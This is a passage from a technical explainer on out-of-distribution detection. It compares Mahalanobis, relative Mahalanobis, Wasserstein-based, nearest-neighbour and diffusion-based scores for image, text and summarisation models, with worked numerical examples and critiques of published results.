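| With both | 0.99 | 4% |

The distance alone beat the highest class probability but not ODIN, which adjusts both the class probabilities and the input. Much of the method's success therefore came from the refinements, which a later paper's "Mahalanobis" baseline may not include.

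House numbers are far-OOD data for this network. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 0.69 across four near-OOD comparisons in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025).

### Doing without classes

Without class labels, one can fit a single mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀ to all the reference data:

D₀²(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

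*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) calls this the marginal Mahalanobis distance and abbreviates it to MMD, which is also the usual abbreviation for maximum mean discrepancy.

The class-free distance can miss inputs that fall between classes. Suppose there are equal numbers of politics articles, centred on −5, and business articles, centred on 5, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Together they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An article at 0 is five standard deviations from either class mean, so its class-based D² is 25. Its class-free D² is 0, which is lower than the 0.96 for a typical politics article at −5.

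### The Relative Mahalanobis distance

The class-free distance is more useful as something to subtract. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, define the Relative Mahalanobis distance as

relative distance(z) = minimum over classes c of D_c²(z) − D₀²(z)

where D_c² is the squared distance to class c under the shared covariance matrix. For Gaussian models, this ranks inputs in the same way as a likelihood ratio, which compares the density of z under the best-fitting class with its density under a model of all the data.

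The subtraction removes variation unrelated to the classes. Suppose embeddings have 1,024 independent coordinates and two equally common classes differ only in the first, where their means are −6 and 6. Every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A near-OOD article lies at 0 on the first coordinate and has typical values on the others.

The first coordinate adds 36 to this OOD article's class-based distance, compared with an average of 1 for an ID article. But the other 1,023 coordinates add about 1,023 to both distances, with a standard deviation of 45. This chance variation is larger than the difference of 35, so the AUROC is only about 0.71. In the relative distance, the other coordinates cancel because they have the same mean and variance within each class as in the whole dataset. An ID article then scores about 0 on average and the OOD article scores 36, so they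 are easy to separate.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two datasets differed clearly along the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked much the same along the rest, which still contributed a large part of the total distance.

The gain from subtracting depended on how the model was trained. The table gives AUROC for three kinds of data. CLINC is a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, and its OOD requests are for things the assistant does not support.

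| ID data (OOD data) | Training | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | From scratch | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| | Pretrained ViT | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | Pretrained and fine-tuned ViT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CLINC (unsupported requests) | Pretrained BERT | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| | Pretrained and fine-tuned BERT | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DNA sequences (other DNA) | From scratch | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| | Pretrained BERT | 0.48 | 0.60 |
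| | Pretrained and fine-tuned BERT | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning these models on the ID classes removed the advantage of the relative distance on images and requests. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves little to subtract. Janiak and colleagues compared many more image models and also found that the relative distance helped most in those not fine-tuned on the ID data.

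DNA was the exception. As the network trained from scratch, the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53 even though test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy, but its final AUROC of 0.69 was only slightly above the 0.67 of the highest class probability, which is much simpler to compute.

The cancellation can also hide far OOD data. If a recipe lies 100 standard deviations away along a coordinate that doesn't distinguish the classes, that deviation adds 10,000 to both distances in the example and leaves the relative distance unchanged, so checking the ordinary distance too makes sense. With only one class, the two distances are identical and the relative distance is always 0, so a model without classes needs other background data to compare with.

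### The Wasserstein distance from one point

To compute a Wasserstein distance for a single input, we treat the input as a distribution with all of its mass at one point x. The only possible transport plan then moves all the reference data to x, so no optimisation is needed. W₂² is the average squared distance from x to a reference point z.

To simplify this average, write x − z as (x − μ) − (z − μ) and expand the square:

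‖x − z‖² = ‖x − μ‖² − 2 (x − μ)·(z − μ) + ‖z − μ‖²

The middle term averages to 0 because the deviations z − μ average to 0. The last term averages to the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, or tr Σ. Therefore

W₂²(x, reference data) = ‖x − μ‖² + tr Σ

The total variance is the same for every input, so W₂ ranks inputs by their Euclidean distance from the mean. This holds for any reference distribution with finite variance.

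For the covariance matrix diag(100, 1), the total variance is 101. The points A and B from the earlier example have the following distances.

| Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | W₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 100 + 101 = 201 |
| B = (0, 5) | 5 | 25 | 25 + 101 = 126 |

B is further from the reference data than A by Mahalanobis distance, but closer by W₂. If the data is Gaussian, about 61% of reference points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, while only about four in a million have a larger one than B. B still gets a low W₂ score because it is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance than over 60% of the reference points.

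W₂² also can't fall below the total variance, which is 101 here. An input exactly at the mean has a W₂² of 101, and the average for reference points is 202, so a large value does not by itself indicate an unusual input.

The two measures rank inputs in the same order if the variance is equal in all directions. Rescaling the embeddings so that every direction has a variance of 1 makes this true. The ordinary distance from the mean is then the Mahalanobis distance, and W₂² = D² + d. Any difference in their rankings therefore comes from the ground cost. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean distinguished CIFAR-10 images (ID) from small ImageNet photographs (OOD) better than the ordinary distance did. Rescaling doesn't always help, because it gives a lot of weight to directions in which the reference data barely varies.

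W₁ doesn't always rank inputs by their distance from the mean. If three reference points are at 0 and one is at 10, their mean is 2.5. An input at 2.5 is closer to the data than one at 0 under W₂, but farther under W₁, because its average distance to the four points is 3.75, compared with 2.5 for the input at 0.

### WOOD compares class probabilities

Several published OOD scores have "Wasserstein" or "optimal transport" in their names but don't compute the distance from one embedding to the reference data. *WOOD* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), for example, scores an input by the Wasserstein distance between its predicted class probabilities and the closest one-hot label, which gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0.

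Their simplest ground cost is 0 for leaving probability in its class and 1 for moving it to any other. Suppose that a classifier gives an article probabilities of 0.7 for politics, 0.2 for business and 0.1 for sport. To turn these into the label "politics", the 0.7 stays where it is and the remaining 0.3 has to move, at a cost of 0.3. In general, the distance to the label of class k is 1 − p_k, and the smallest distance is

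WOOD score = 1 − (highest class probability)

With this ground cost, WOOD ranks inputs exactly as the highest class probability does, the standard baseline in OOD detection. Computing the score therefore only requires finding the largest probability, although the paper estimates a computing time proportional to the cube of the number of classes.

With the paper's other ground cost, which depends on the predicted probabilities, the score is one minus the sum of their squares, or 0.46 in this example. Both scores are highest when all classes are equally likely. A transport distance could add information if the ground cost between similar classes were low. Splitting the probability between "cat" and "dog" would then raise the score less than splitting it between "cat" and "truck".

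WOOD differs from the baseline in its training. The classifier learns both to label ID images correctly and to give high WOOD scores to a supply of OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, WOOD with the simple ground cost had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.962 for ODIN and 0.934 for the Mahalanobis distance. When the threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, WOOD missed 0.05% of the house numbers, while the other two missed 16% and 19%.

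ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance used classifiers that had not been trained on OOD images, so this comparison doesn't show that the Wasserstein score itself is better. A fairer test would train the same classifier on the same OOD images and then compare the scores.

### OTOD compares the coordinates of one vector

*Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (Gao, He and Pu, 2025) proposes OTOD, a score that uses no reference data when it is applied to an input. OTOD scales the input's embedding to length 1 and treats the result as a distribution. It computes the W₁ distance from this distribution to a vector of zeros and to what the paper calls a mean vector, and keeps the smaller distance.

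If we treat an embedding's coordinates as equally weighted points on a line, its W₁ distance to the zero vector is the average absolute value of the coordinates. This is 0.25 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), although both vectors have length 1. The distance therefore reflects how concentrated the embedding is in a few coordinates, but not which ones. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) have the same distance, even if one represents a typical politics article and the other resembles nothing in the reference data.

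The full OTOD score averages the results of the same calculation on the embedding, the classifier's raw outputs and its class probabilities. Gao and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and six OOD datasets. The average AUROC was 0.75 for the embedding part alone, 0.79 for the highest class probability and 0.80 for all three parts of OTOD together. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, OTOD had an average FPR95 of 34%, compared with 39% for the highest class probability, and both had an AUROC of 0.90.

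The paper's comparison with the Mahalanobis distance is less reliable. For one network on CIFAR-10, the results for the Mahalanobis distance and for an unrelated method are identical on all six datasets, probably because of a copying error. The paper also proves an upper limit on how far apart the average scores of ID and OOD inputs can be. It presents this limit as evidence that OTOD detects large shifts, but showing this would require a lower limit.

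### The conditional-entropy method compares a batch with the reference data

Feng and colleagues' method transports mass between the reference data and new inputs, but it needs a batch of new inputs to score any one of them.

1. Compute a smoothed transport plan between the reference embeddings and the batch with the Sinkhorn algorithm.
2. For each new input, find what share of its mass comes from each reference point.
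3. Take the entropy of these shares, −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, as the OOD score. Entropy is low when most of the mass comes from a few points and high when the mass comes evenly from many.

With six reference points, an input that gets 90% of its mass from one point and 2% from each of the others has an entropy of 0.49, while one that gets equal amounts from all six has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79. An ID input should have close neighbours in the reference data, while an OOD input should be about equally far from every reference point.

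An input's score depends on the other inputs in its batch. For example, suppose two reference articles lie at 0 and 10 and a new article lies at 5, with ordinary distance as the ground cost and a smoothing weight of 1.

- If it is the only article in the batch, it must receive all the mass from both reference articles. Its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, but so is that of any other article scored alone.
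- In a batch with articles at 0 and 10, it still has an entropy of 0.69, while the others are close to 0. The method correctly picks it out.
- In a batch with only one other article, at 0, that article takes nearly all the mass from the reference article at 0. The new article gets almost everything from the one at 10, and its entropy falls to 0.04.

Larger batches with a more representative mix should make such cases less common. When Feng and colleagues varied the batch size, their method did better than SSD, which is based on the Mahalanobis distance, on batches of more than 32 inputs.

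Their main results use the full test set as one batch. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.84. On a network trained the same way, SSD reached 0.68, and a method based on the distance to nearby training images reached 0.70. Those two methods score each input separately, so they had less information. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the entropy method still accepted 77% of CIFAR-10 images, so detection was far from reliable.

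### OT-DETECTOR compares a batch with class names

*OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also transports a batch of test images, but to the names of the ID classes instead of to ID images. It uses CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable embeddings, to embed the test images and a phrase such as "a photo of a jay" for each class. Each test image sends out an equal share of the mass and each class name receives an equal share, with cosine distance as the ground cost.

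For each image, the method combines the largest amount of mass sent to any single class name with the total transport cost. An image is more likely to be OOD if its mass is spread over many names or has a high transport cost. Before the transport step, the method takes 256 random crops of each image and combines the 20 that CLIP classifies most clearly, keeping only crops that match the label of the whole image.

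With the 1,000 ImageNet categories as ID classes, OT-DETECTOR had an average AUROC of 0.945 and an average FPR95 of 23.7% on four OOD datasets. A simpler CLIP method, which takes the highest probability over the class names, had an FPR95 of 42.7%. Adding the transport scores to that method, without the crops, lowered its FPR95 to 29.5%, so transport accounted for most of the improvement. The strongest competitor, which also compares images with a large set of unrelated words, had an FPR95 of 25.4%.

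Liu and colleagues chose the weighting of the two quantities separately for each OOD dataset, which isn't possible when the OOD data is unknown. Based on their published results, equal weights on all four datasets would have given an average FPR95 of 25.1%, still slightly better than the strongest competitor.

The requirement that every class name receive the same mass is a more serious concern. It suits this benchmark because ImageNet's validation set contains 50 images of each class. But if nearly all the images in a real batch showed jays, the plan would have to send most of their mass to the names of other classes, and ordinary photographs could look out-of-distribution.

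## When does the Mahalanobis distance fail, and what repairs it?

The Mahalanobis distance often fails when the lengths of embeddings vary much more than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before computing the distance usually helps. Other failures come from having too little data to estimate the covariance matrix or from using the wrong layer of the model, and these need different repairs.

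### Testing the two assumptions

The class-based detector assumes that the embeddings within each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested both assumptions on image classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

Two of these classifiers, SwinV2-B and a vision transformer (ViT) trained with a recipe called augreg, have similar accuracy on ImageNet (87.1% and 84.5%). The OOD data was NINCO, a collection of photographs that contain no ImageNet objects. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 58.2% of NINCO images when computed on SwinV2-B's embeddings, but only 31.3% on the ViT's.

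The first test concerned the length of the embeddings, also called the feature norm. If a class is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, nearly all of its embeddings have a length close to √(‖μ‖² + tr Σ). Suppose an embedding has 1,024 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the class mean is 20 units from the origin. The typical length is then √(400 + 1,024) ≈ 37.7, and about 95% of lengths fall between 36.1 and 39.3.

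Müller and Hein sampled embeddings from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with those of the real training embeddings. The real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. For the ViT, the real lengths varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts.

The second test used quantile plots. After subtracting the class means from the embeddings, you sort their values along a single direction and plot them against the values expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian data gives a straight line. SwinV2-B had far too many extreme values for a Gaussian, while the ViT's plot was nearly straight.

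The third test measured how well the shared covariance matrix Σ fits each class. For a class with covariance matrix Σ_c, let A = Σ^(−½) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−½). In coordinates where the shared variance is 1 in every direction, uᵀAu is the relative error in the class's variance along direction u. The average squared error over all directions is

( 2 tr(A²) + (tr A)² ) / ( d(d + 2) )

A class whose variance is 1.5 times the shared variance in every direction gets a value of 0.25. The average over classes was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so the shared matrix was typically wrong by about 50%. For the ViT it was 0.05, which corresponds to about 22%.

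### Why short embeddings escape detection

In SwinV2-B, images with short embeddings received low OOD scores whether or not they came from ImageNet. To isolate the effect of length, Müller and Hein multiplied the NINCO embeddings by a constant and left the ImageNet embeddings unchanged. Doubling the length made the detector catch every NINCO image, and halving it made the detector accept them all. The detector also accepted an embedding of all zeros.

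The 1,024-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A typical ID embedding has a squared Mahalanobis distance D² of 1,024, and 95% of ID embeddings fall below a threshold of about 1,100. An OOD embedding of length 40, perpendicular to the class mean of length 20, has a D² of 40² + 20² = 2,000, so the detector flags it. If the OOD embedding were half as long, its D² would be 20² + 20² = 800, and the detector would accept it. The zero vector has a D² of only 400, lower than that of practically any ID embedding, because ID embeddings lie in a shell around the mean that encloses the origin. The detector would also accept any tight group of OOD inputs near a class mean, because they too would lie inside the shell.

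Black or single-coloured images tend to activate a network only weakly, which gives them short embeddings. This probably explains why the Mahalanobis distance can miss images that look nothing like photographs. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a ViT based on CLIP.

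Short embeddings explain the failure less completely for natural photographs. In many models, NINCO images tend to have longer embeddings than ImageNet images. Varying embedding lengths also make the shared covariance matrix fit worse, so the Mahalanobis distance can miss OOD images whatever the length of their embeddings.

### Scaling embeddings to length 1

Müller and Hein's repair, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length:

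ẑ = z / ‖z‖

One then computes the class means and the covariance matrix from the scaled training embeddings, and scales each new embedding before scoring it. The method requires no retraining and has no settings to tune. In the example, the OOD embeddings of length 20, 40 and 80 all point in the same direction, so after scaling they all have a D² of roughly 2,100, while ID embeddings still average about 1,024.

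For SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the error in class variances from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the quantile plots closer to a straight line. It also spread false alarms more evenly over the classes. At the 95% threshold, the original detector rejected ImageNet images from 634 classes and the scaled one from 728. That is still well below the about 923 classes expected if each of the 50 test images per class had the same 5% chance of rejection.

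Müller and Hein compared the methods on 44 ImageNet models. The table gives the average percentage of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold, first for five OOD datasets together and then for NINCO alone. The ViM detector combines the embedding with the classifier's outputs.

| Score | Five datasets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Mahalanobis, length 1 | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 49.2 |
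| Relative Mahalanobis, length 1 | 38.9 | 43.2 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 54.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9 | 61.5 |
| Highest class probability | 52.7 | 58.9 |

The NINCO results are more trustworthy because most of the other OOD datasets contain some images of ImageNet classes. On NINCO, scaling reduced the share of images that SwinV2-B wrongly accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the ViT without scaling. The best model, a large ConvNeXtV2, accepted 18.4%. Scaling also eliminated all failures on synthetic images for SwinV2-B and the CLIP-based ViT.

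Scaling improved the average result across the five datasets for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions were ViTs trained with augreg, whose embeddings already fitted the assumptions well. For the ViT in the first comparison, scaling raised the share of NINCO images accepted from 31.3% to 35.7%. The lengths of its embeddings were already regular, so scaling may have discarded useful information.

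Good results without scaling can depend on small details of training. Another ViT was fine-tuned from the same pretrained augreg model, but with a different learning rate and different image augmentations. It was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 85.1%, yet the unscaled distance accepted 69.8% of NINCO images as ID. Checking how much embedding lengths vary on ID data would give some warning of this problem without any OOD data.

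### Why the distance works despite a poor fit

The Mahalanobis distance often detects OOD data even when its assumptions are clearly wrong. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, trace this to directions in which the reference data hardly varies. D² divides the squared deviation along each eigenvector by the variance there, so a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 where the variance is 1, but 25 where it is 0.01. A small deviation along a direction in which the reference data is almost constant can therefore make an OOD input stand out.

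Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. They sorted the 512 directions by variance and separated the first nine from the rest. Those nine accounted for about 70% of the variance.

| Directions used | Classification accuracy | OOD detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| Remaining 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |
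| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |

The remaining directions were nearly useless for telling the ten classes apart, but the detector relied entirely on them to detect house numbers. Lee and colleagues had justified their detector by its connection with softmax classification, but that doesn't seem to explain why it works here. A distance that ignores classes also did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.939.

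If the Mahalanobis distance uses information that the classifier ignores, combining it with a score based on class probabilities should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the detector, which usually improved detection. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, they tuned the detector on images of house numbers and tested it on small ImageNet photographs. Adding ODIN's score raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86.

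Low-variance directions do not always help. When Ren and colleagues compared CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, the directions with the most variance distinguished the datasets and the others added mostly noise. Janiak and colleagues found that the useful directions also depend on the model. One ViT got its best detection results mainly from low-variance directions, while some other models came close to their best results with only a few high-variance ones. A fixed rule for discarding directions would therefore work well for some models and badly for others.

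### Predicting failure and tuning the scaling

Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to predict from in-distribution data alone how well the Mahalanobis distance will work on a given model. Their predictor is the product m · |s|.

- The local dimension m describes how many directions the data fills around a typical embedding. If doubling the radius around it multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵐ, the local dimension is m. Janiak and colleagues estimate it from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours.
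- The spectral slope s describes how quickly variance within classes falls from one eigenvector to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest.

Across models, a lower product went with better detection. They suggest this is because reliable detection needs compact classes when the data's local dimension is low, but can work with looser classes when it is higher. This explanation doesn't fit the formula very well. They treat a steep slope as a sign of compact classes, which should make detection easier, yet a steeper slope raises the product, and a higher product went with worse detection.

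They use the same predictor to decide how much of an embedding's length to remove. Instead of dividing by the length itself, they divide by the length raised to a power β:

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

With β = 0 the embedding stays the same, and with β = 1 its length becomes 1. Values in between make lengths more similar. For example, β = 0.5 changes lengths of 25 and 100 to 5 and 10. Negative values exaggerate the differences, and values above 1 reverse them, so that the longest embeddings become the shortest.

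To choose β, Janiak and colleagues compute m · |s| on ID data for β from −2 to 2 and pick the most pronounced turning point inside that range. For most models this point is a maximum, even though a lower product is better when comparing different models. They acknowledge that a pattern across models need not hold within one model. They also fit a formula based on the local dimension and the eigenvalues to the variation in log D² among ID inputs. As β changed within a model, the median rank correlation between the formula's values and this variation was only about 0.54.

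The tuned exponent gave a small improvement on 12 transformer models tested on the same five OOD datasets.

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, tuned β | 35.3% |
| Mahalanobis, length 1 | 36.0% |
| Mahalanobis, no scaling | 37.2% |
| ViM | 38.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 40.1% |
| Highest class probability | 52.7% |

Tuning beat scaling to length 1 on nine of the 12 models. Most of the average gain came from two ViTs on which scaling to length 1 made detection worse. On each of these, the tuned version accepted 2.9 percentage points fewer OOD images than scaling to length 1 and did about as well as no scaling. Tuning therefore helps mainly by avoiding scaling where it would do harm.

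### Too few samples for the covariance matrix

Even when the data is perfectly Gaussian, a covariance matrix estimated from too few inputs overfits them, so new ID inputs look too far away. For 1,024 dimensions, one mean and one covariance matrix, standard formulas for Gaussian data give the following averages.

| Reference inputs | Average D² of reference inputs | Average D² of new ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
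| 1,100 | 1,023 | about 15,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,023 | 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 1,141 |
| 50,000 | 1,024 | 1,045 |

With 2,000 reference inputs, a threshold based on their own scores would flag almost every new ID input. Setting the threshold with separate ID inputs corrects this, but distances computed from the estimated covariance matrix still rank inputs poorly. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues estimated from 2,000 inputs range from about 0.08 to 2.9, so the distance gives some directions 36 times as much weight as others by chance.

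Shrinkage reduces this error by making the estimated variances more equal. A simple version adds a constant λ to the variance in every direction, as Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, do:

Σ_shrunk = Σ + λI

With λ = 1, the eigenvalues in the example range from 1.08 to 3.9, so the largest weight is only 3.6 times the smallest. Shrinkage also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer inputs than dimensions.

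Too much shrinkage removes the benefit of the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example with covariance matrix diag(100, 1), the point A = (10, 0) had a D² of 1 and B = (0, 5) had a D² of 25. With λ = 10, these fall to 0.91 and 2.27. Once λ exceeds 32, A scores higher than B, as it does with ordinary distance. Shrinkage most affects the low-variance directions, which are the hardest to estimate but were the most useful for detecting house numbers.

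The right λ also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If the embeddings are scaled to length 1, the variances of their coordinates add up to at most 1, so in 1,024 dimensions they average less than 0.001. A λ of 0.01, which would barely matter in the examples above, would then be larger than most of the variances.

### Choosing a layer

Most image detectors measure the distance at the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) found in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* that this can be a poor choice for medical images. They trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using only scans without pacemakers or other devices. In one test, they used scans with pacemakers as the OOD data. In another, they trained the network on scans of men and used scans of women as the OOD data.

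They measured the distance after each operation in the network, averaging over image positions to get one vector. They used a separate covariance matrix for each class. The AUROC values for ResNet18, a small image network, were as follows.

| Score | Pacemakers | Scans of women |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, sum over several layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
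| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

At the last hidden layer, the distance was barely better than chance. Training a network to recognise fluid does little to preserve information about pacemakers in its final layers. The best single layer did much better, but Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify it only by using the OOD scans, and it differed between the two tests. The sum without the last layer weighted its layers equally, so setting the weights required no OOD data.

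Experiments with artificial marks gave a similar result. Grey squares and white rings were easiest to detect at different depths, and the weights that worked best for one made the other harder to detect. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore propose using several detectors, each covering a different part of the network, and flagging a scan if any detector flags it. On pacemaker scans and scans of women combined, this system had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ID and OOD scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum of layers.

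However, they chose the thresholds using the same kinds of OOD data, so 71.4% is what the system could achieve with ideal settings. Adding detectors also raises the number of false alarms. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of ID scans, together they flag 18.5%.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score avoids the Gaussian assumption. It measures the distance from a new embedding to the k-th closest embedding in the reference set. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual reference input can make OOD inputs near it look normal. A larger k prevents this, but can give high scores to ID inputs from groups with fewer than k members.

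This score also works for shapes that a mean and a covariance matrix cannot describe. If the reference embeddings lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, their mean is at the centre. An input at the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although no reference input is near it. Its nearest neighbour is 1 unit away, further than for any input on the circle.

In high dimensions, though, the nearest-neighbour score can miss an important deviation because ordinary variation hides it. Suppose 1,023 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 0.1. An OOD input is typical on the first 1,023 but lies 3 units, or 30 standard deviations, from the mean on the last. This adds 900 to its D², which is easy to detect because D² varies by only about 45 among ID inputs. But it adds only about 9 to the squared distances between the input and the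 reference embeddings. Those squared distances are usually around 2,000 and vary by much more than 9, so the nearest-neighbour score has an AUROC of only about 0.55.

More reference data helps only slowly, for the same reason that Wasserstein distances are hard to estimate in high dimensions. One could divide the coordinates by their standard deviations before looking for neighbours, but accounting for correlations between them again requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix.

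Nearest-neighbour scores also need more memory than the Mahalanobis distance. Storing 1.28 million ImageNet embeddings with 1,024 coordinates each takes about 5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while the class means and shared covariance matrix take about 8 megabytes.

In Müller and Hein's experiments, the nearest-neighbour score did worse than the scaled Mahalanobis distance on all 44 ImageNet models, even though it also used embeddings of length 1. It did better than the unscaled distance on at least one model, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together. On that model, the unscaled distance accepted 95.5% of OOD images, the nearest-neighbour score 47.0% and the scaled distance 44.5%.

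### Does the choice of detector matter for large models?

Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more flexible detector on 59 pairs of a pretrained model and a task, 51 with images and eight with text. They did not fine-tune the models or use class labels, so they used the class-free form of the Mahalanobis distance.

Their other detector, ReSCOPED, works as follows.

1. Add noise to the reference embeddings and train a small diffusion model to remove it. From this, the model learns the score s(z), which is the direction in which the log density of the noisy embeddings rises fastest, together with how steeply it rises.
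2. For each embedding, compute T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves around z.
3. Record the usual values of T on ID data, and give a high OOD score to any input whose T is rare, whether it is too high or too low.

For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, the score is s(z) = −z and κ is the number of dimensions d. T is then ‖z‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical inputs and 0 at the mean. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, ReSCOPED would flag an input at the mean. Also flagging unusually low values of D² would give the Mahalanobis distance the same ability and catch the zero vector in the earlier example.

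The table compares AUROC for some of the combinations. DINOv3 is an image model trained without labels, tested here with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data and two near-OOD datasets. Qwen3, like BERT, is a language model. For CLINC, the OOD data is requests that a virtual assistant doesn't support. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, and its OOD data is text from other sources.

| Model and ID data | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
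|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small, ImageNet | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3 base, ImageNet | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3 large, ImageNet | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| BERT, CLINC | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| BERT, SST | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, CLINC | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SST | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-4B, CLINC | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-4B, SST | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The better detector depended on the model and the data when models were small, but the two detectors performed almost equally well with the largest DINOv3 and Qwen3 models. Barkley and colleagues conclude that once models are large enough, the quality of the embeddings matters more than the choice of detector. If so, the Mahalanobis distance is the more practical choice, because ReSCOPED requires a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters and takes an extra 5.4 milliseconds per input on Qwen3-4B.

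However, a larger model did not always improve detection. On SST, the Mahalanobis distance did better with BERT than with Qwen3-4B. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, its AUROC fell from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 to 0.983 with the large one. Two detectors with nearly equal AUROCs may miss different inputs, so combining them might still help.

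## How well do embedding distances work for models that generate text?

Embedding distances detect far-OOD text almost perfectly in summarisation models, but they often miss near-OOD text, and they do much worse on translation. A model that generates text has no classes, so it has no class means to measure distances from. It has two embeddings, one for the text it reads and one for the text it writes. It also assigns a probability to every token it writes, which provides another way to detect OOD text with little extra computation.

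### Perplexity

Perplexity summarises the probabilities of the output tokens. If a model reads the input x and writes T tokens, y₁ to y_T, its perplexity is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x and the earlier output tokens) )

If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. A high value means that the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it generated, so perplexity indicates the model's confidence, as the highest class probability does for a classifier.

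Bad outputs can have low perplexity, though. Suppose the BBC summariser gives each word of a good summary a probability of 1/4, because the news could be worded in many other ways. Given a CNN article, it writes the stock phrase "All images are copyrighted". The first word has a probability of 0.1, but each of the next three has a probability of 0.9, because the phrase nearly always continues that way. The stock phrase has a perplexity of 1.9, lower than the good summary's 4.

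Ren and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their summariser. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, so the model was usually more confident on these unfamiliar articles than on familiar ones.

### Distances for inputs and outputs

Ren and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the average embeddings of the BBC articles and another to those of the articles' human-written summaries. The input distance is how far a new article lies from the first Gaussian, and the output distance is how far the model's summary of it lies from the second. The input distance can be computed before the model writes anything.

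Ren and colleagues take the background data for the Relative Mahalanobis distance from C4, a large collection of English web pages, so D₀² is now the squared Mahalanobis distance to the C4 data.

The output version fits the background Gaussian to summaries that the model generates from the web pages, so it requires no human-written ones. The background also includes the faulty text that the model tends to produce on unfamiliar input, which makes similar faults easier to recognise.

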